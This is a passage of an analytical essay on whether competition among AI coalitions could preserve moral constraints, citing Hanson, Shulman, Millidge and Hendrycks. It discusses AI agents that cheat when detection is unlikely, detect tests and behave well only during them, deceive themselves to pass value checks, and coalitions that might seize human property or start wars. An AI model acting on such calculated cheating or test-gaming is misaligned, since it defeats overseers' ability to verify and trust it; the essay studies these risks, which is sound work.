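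Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *Our Big Oops* that human culture has already lost most of the variety that selection needs. He says that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and when war, famine or disease ruined one, its neighbours soon replaced it. These gave way to a few hundred national cultures, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, so norms can drift in harmful directions for a long time without any rival doing visibly better. In *Cultural Network Structure*, he says he thinks modularity helps group selection most. Modularity is roughly how many more ties people have within their own cluster than outside it.

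Hanson gives no measurements for these claims. The surveys described earlier suggest that he exaggerates how uniform the world has become, since they found an average F_ST of 0.08 between neighbouring countries. A reader of the second post also doubted Hanson's claim that most scholars of cultural evolution regard group selection as a key force. His general point still agrees with the models, in which groups stay different only if members learn mainly from one another.

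AI coalitions may also be too alike for selection between them to work well. Agents in rival firms can run on the same model, read the same internet and constantly use one another's services. Hanson expects AIs to add to selection only if they are free to develop cultures independent of human ones. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) warns that AI output simplifies the world it describes, so models that learn from it lose variety, and culture may lose variety in a similar way as it fills with AI material.

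### Exact copies, borrowed values and mergers

A coalition can copy AI agents exactly, which gives them a great advantage over people in keeping a norm. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked out the consequences for emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Most minds would object to deletion, so the gains would go to groups of copies that cared more about the group than about themselves. He calls such a group a superorganism and expects it to outbid self-interested emulations for computer time until they could not afford to run. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial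 intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

Superorganisms made of AI copies would also keep their values. Their makers could test a saved copy's loyalty in staged situations, and each working copy would disappear before experience could change it. Suppose one copying in a thousand loses a constraint and nothing restores it. If each copy is made from the previous one, half of all lineages have lost the constraint after about 700 copyings. If every copy is made from the saved original, only about one in a thousand lacks it at any time.

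If coalitions differ from one another but each consists of exact copies, F_ST is 1, and a constraint would spread if it gave its coalition any net advantage. Copying need not be perfect. If half of the coalitions were built to keep a constraint, half were not, and a few members of each departed from their coalition's rule, F_ST would still be high.

| Members who depart from their coalition's rule | F_ST | The group effect must exceed the individual cost by a factor of |
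|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.8 |

The factor was 11 or 12 between neighbouring countries. Nobody has tested whether the simple threshold holds for AI coalitions, but if it does, free riding would be a much smaller obstacle for them than it was for human groups.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values makes copies of an emulation less productive. Copies that do different jobs have to adapt to them, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A single standard copy would do every job worse than a specialist. Hanson notes that a brain has more unified values than a family, and a firm more than a nation. He expects a similar pattern among emulations, with shared values reaching somewhat further than they do now. Contracts and property rights could supply most of the other gains. For example, an emulation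 could agree before its creation to end when it can no longer pay for its keep.

Shulman also recognises that competition could make values less stable. If a slight lead in productivity lets one lineage expand enormously, rivals may have to adopt any change that makes their members work faster, even one that might alter those members' values. A coalition that checks each new version for lost moral constraints would fall behind one that skips the check.

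Today's language models only partly fit the picture of exact copies. Two copies of a model have identical parameters but can follow different norms, because a norm may be stored outside the parameters. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a few lines of standing instructions determined whether an agent worked carefully, and most of Chen's agents adopted whatever habits their group seemed to have.

Uniformity within coalitions also doesn't help if all the coalitions choose the same supplier, because the speed of selection between groups depends on the variance between them. That variance is 0.25 if five of ten coalitions keep a constraint, 0.09 if one does, and zero if all or none do.

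Norms would probably spread by imitation faster among AI coalitions than among villages. A villager who adopts a neighbouring village's norm does badly at first, because everyone around him keeps the old one. A coalition could replace the instructions of all its agents overnight, so the new norm would be common from the first day. A useful constraint might then spread faster than any human norm has. But a coalition could drop a constraint just as easily as soon as it became inconvenient. Selection also requires coalitions to differ, and they would stop differing once they all copied the current leader. All of this is inference, since nobody has measured how quickly organisations copy one another's AI values.

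Millidge suggests that AIs might also merge by agreeing on a joint set of goals. A coalition would then have to offer goals that newcomers could accept, so broadly acceptable values would attract followers, as he thinks liberalism did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One critic pointed out that AIs can merge without sharing values. If an AI whose goal is to make paper clips has 99 per cent of the bargaining power, it can absorb one whose goal is to make staples by giving staples 1 per cent of the weight in its own goals, and both gain.

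When AI coalitions merge and weight each party's goals by its power, a weaker party's moral constraint may not survive, although goals that come in quantities can survive in proportion to their owner's power. Suppose the weaker party would never deceive a customer, and the merged coalition turns this rule into a penalty of 100 units per deception with a weight of 1 per cent. The coalition will then deceive customers whenever that earns more than about 1 unit. To keep the constraint intact, the weaker party would have to make it a condition of joining and have enough power to insist.

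### A rule against cheating and a rule against a weapon

Even perfect copying cannot preserve a constraint that makes its coalition lose. Two constraints illustrate the earlier condition for norms that weaken the whole group, F_ST × (b − k) > c. One forbids agents from cheating a partner, and the other forbids them from using a weapon that would decide a war.

| | Never cheat a partner | Never use the weapon |
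|---|---|---|
| Cost to the member (c) | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit to the group (b) | 10 | 5 |
| Cost to the group (k) | 1 | 30 |
| F_ST × (b − k) at an F_ST of 0.1 | 0.9, so the norm declines | −2.5, so it declines |
| F_ST × (b − k) at an F_ST of 1 | 9, so it spreads | −25, so it declines faster |

An agent that never cheats gives up profits that a less honest colleague would take, but the coalition gains because outsiders are willing to deal with it. Free riding is the main threat to such a norm, and exact copying removes that threat. If the coalition collects all its agents' earnings, the 2 units count toward k instead of c, and honesty is still profitable.

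An agent gains no advantage over the rest of its coalition by breaking the rule against the weapon, because the whole coalition shares the loss from not firing. The gain goes to a rival without the rule. As with honesty in the ports that faced plundering rivals, penalties within the coalition could only delay the rule's decline.

The rule against the weapon is even less likely to hold among Shulman's superorganisms. In his example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism would regard it as no worse than the routine deletion of copies, and its survivors could rebuild with captured hardware. Growing back tenfold takes a little over three doublings, and Shulman cites economic models in which an emulation economy doubles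 every few weeks or faster. The loyalty that stops members from cheating one another also makes them willing to start a war that humans would avoid.

Hendrycks gives a related example in which human leaders decide whether to use AI weapons that fight without supervision. They think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the weapons, but expect certain defeat if only the enemy has them. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country may take the risk. A constraint against letting AI weapons fight unsupervised would then disappear, although nobody wanted that result.

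The persistence of many coalitions could reduce k. Suppose there are ten equal coalitions and one destroys another and takes its resources. If the other eight then combine against it, the attacker loses everything. Let q be the chance that they do. The attacker has twice its original resources with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise, so it gains on average only if q is below one half. With only two coalitions, none would be left to respond. A weapon that could destroy all rivals at once would remove this deterrent however many coalitions there were.

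Agreements to show the same restraint can also reduce k. Hendrycks cites the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that hostile governments can reach and keep such agreements, if imperfectly. In that case, though, the treaty protects the constraint, and competition works against both the treaty and the constraint.

### Agents that calculate when to cheat

A constraint that helps its coalition is still in danger if a rival can get the same benefit without holding the value. Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one instructed to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and can also commit crimes when nobody is looking, so he expects it to win. If cheating in a deal earns 5 units and detection costs 40 in lost business, the second AI can cheat only when detection is unlikely enough for it to profit.

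| Situation | Agent that never cheats | Agent that calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is 20% likely | 0 | 0, since cheating would lose 3 on average |
| Detection is 10% likely | 0 | gains 1 |
| Detection is 10% likely, but partners can tell the two apart and demand safeguards from the one that calculates, at a cost to it of 3 | 0 | loses 3 |

Detection alone never gives a scrupulous agent an advantage over a calculating one. As long as the odds of being caught are high, the calculating agent behaves the same way, so competition between coalitions cannot select between them. For the value itself to spread, partners must be able to recognise it and offer its holders deals that they refuse to others.

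It is unclear whether anyone could tell if an AI was truly committed to moral constraints. Shulman relies on psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of an emulation's software. Millidge thinks AIs may be easier to monitor than people because an observer can read their internal states. Hendrycks is more doubtful, because a capable agent could detect tests and behave well only during them, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. An agent might even pass an honest check of its beliefs by deceiving itself, as people do when they sincerely overrate their own fairness.

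Millidge bases his optimism on an account of where values come from. He argues that rules such as those against stealing and killing summarize experience of what makes others retaliate. People follow them because they cannot work out the consequences of each act, and societies pass them on because they make cooperation possible. He expects similar rules among AIs under several conditions, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory of how others have behaved, and limits on how much an agent can compute. He concedes that if AIs could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, they might cooperate a great deal without having values in the moral philosopher's sense.

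Critics of the talk replied that calculation on that scale is common. Ordinary people revise many habits and rules of thumb as soon as they stop working, for example by switching to a better kind of appointment calendar. An agent that cooperates because it benefits will stop when the benefit ends. Friendship is different because people value it for itself. In the discussion, Millidge largely agreed that competition does not reliably produce goodness, but maintained that it can and that it did in human evolution.

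That example deserves more weight than his critics gave it, because people did come to care about fairness for its own sake. If Richerson, Boyd and Henrich are right that enforced norms came to shape human instincts, sincere attachment to those norms was the easiest way for people to be reliably acceptable to their neighbours. People cannot choose their feelings at will or have their motives rewritten before a negotiation. Agents whose owners can edit them don't have that limitation, so they may not become sincere the way humans did. This is an inference, and training could also leave AI systems with habits that their owners find hard to remove.

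### Whether humans would be inside the group

The models and much of the evidence on human groups point to norms that protect a group's members but not outsiders. Hendrycks expects the same of AIs. He argues that group selection makes animals kind to their own troop and vicious to others, and that AIs will have far more in common with one another than with people. He also argues that a coalition of AIs and humans would lose to one of AIs alone unless the humans contributed something. Reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer in return, and he notes that humans cooperate with one another but hardly ever with ravens.

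The condition for norms that weaken the group makes his point precise. If a coalition uses 10 units of resources to protect its human members and they contribute 12, the constraint helps the coalition. If AIs later do most of the work and the human contribution falls to 2, the coalition loses 8 units by keeping the constraint. An AI coalition that planned ahead might drop the constraint before then. Suppose dealing fairly with people earns it 10 units a year, and seizing their property would bring in 50 once. Dealing fairly brings in more if the coalition expects the relationship to last more than five years, but if it expects people to have nothing to offer after three, it gains more by seizing their property now.

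Hendrycks is less convincing when he assumes that group membership depends on likeness. Human groups have often used other criteria, as when the Nuer assimilated captured Dinka, and most of the models Chen tested favoured agents that shared an arbitrary team name. People could presumably build coalitions whose agents count certain humans as members. But these coalitions would still have to compete with others that exclude humans, so the rule that includes humans would face the same competitive pressure as any other moral constraint.

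Another reply is that the Persian and Roman empires were famous for leaving local religions and customs alone, and that communities under them could be more secure in their way of life than if they had been independent. Competition among empires would then favour those that offered communities the most attractive terms. But Persian and Roman subjects paid taxes and supplied soldiers, so the example shows that a strong power may treat the weak well when it needs them.

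Even if humans had nothing to offer, AI coalitions might treat them fairly to reassure potential allies. A middling coalition considering an alliance with a stronger one has reason to ask how the stronger one treats those who cannot retaliate, since a coalition that broke its promises to humans might also break those it made to a weak ally. Fair treatment of humans would then improve a coalition's reputation and help it compete. No model or experiment covered here tests this idea, and a human analogy counts against it, because few people judge a business partner by how he treats cattle. Reputation would protect humans better if AI coalitions regarded them as parties to agreements and not as livestock, which again depends on where they draw the boundary.

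### Rules about which AI systems spread

Competition rewards whatever the rules make profitable, as Pilgrim and colleagues showed for single populations of rivals in two markets. This suggests institutions could favour moral constraints directly, by changing what a coalition gains from having them.

Hendrycks proposes several such institutions. Regulators could approve AI systems before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Developers could give each agent an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews planned acts and blocks the immoral ones. He also describes an AI Leviathan, in which many AIs combine to restrain any that seize power. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early human groups restrained would-be tyrants this way.

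The models of punishment imply that such policing would take few resources to maintain but would be hard to start. Its success also depends on the balance of power. If the largest of ten coalitions has 40 per cent of all resources, the others can restrain it together, but at 55 per cent they probably cannot. Hendrycks acknowledges that power tends to concentrate, and that AIs capable of combining against a tyrant could also combine against people. He suggests making AIs' spread depend on human wellbeing, but expects that selection will eventually favour AIs that get round any such requirement.

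Penalties work for the rule against cheating. If cheating earns 5 units and the authorities detect one case in ten, a fine of more than 50 makes it unprofitable for every coalition, including those that follow rules only out of self-interest. Penalties do not work for the rule against the decisive weapon, because a coalition that has won the war will not pay the fine, so that rule needs inspections before anyone can break it.

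Shulman describes how rival coalitions could enforce a ban on weapons. Each would send copies of its own members to a joint team that would search every territory. The team would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, and its messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. After each inspection the copies would revert to an earlier saved version and forget what they had seen, so a state could let them in without revealing its secrets. With enough members, the arrangement would become a single world authority. Shulman thinks such an authority could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and that the best safeguard is to choose the character of the first emulations carefully.

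Such an authority would protect a moral constraint by ending the competition between coalitions that was supposed to protect it. The outcome would then depend on the values the authority's founders held when they joined, and perhaps on the balance of power among them.

Hanson would rather strengthen selection. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that capitalism will select well-adapted AI cultures, provided that people don't shield AIs from the market out of fondness or legally tie them to human culture out of fear. One reader objected that the most obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. By "adaptive" Hanson means roughly whatever lets a culture last and spread, so a culture's ban on a decisive weapon would count as maladaptive if it caused that culture to lose.

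His proposal for human societies, in *the end of culture*, leaves more room for moral aims. He wants people to steer culture deliberately, using betting markets that estimate a group's long-run success and leaders who gain or lose their jobs as the estimates change. Since most people do not care about that kind of success, he suggests that the markets could instead estimate the date of something people do want, such as a million people living in space or an end to ageing for ordinary humans. Incentives tied to such dates would discourage a coalition from eliminating people, but not from lying to them.
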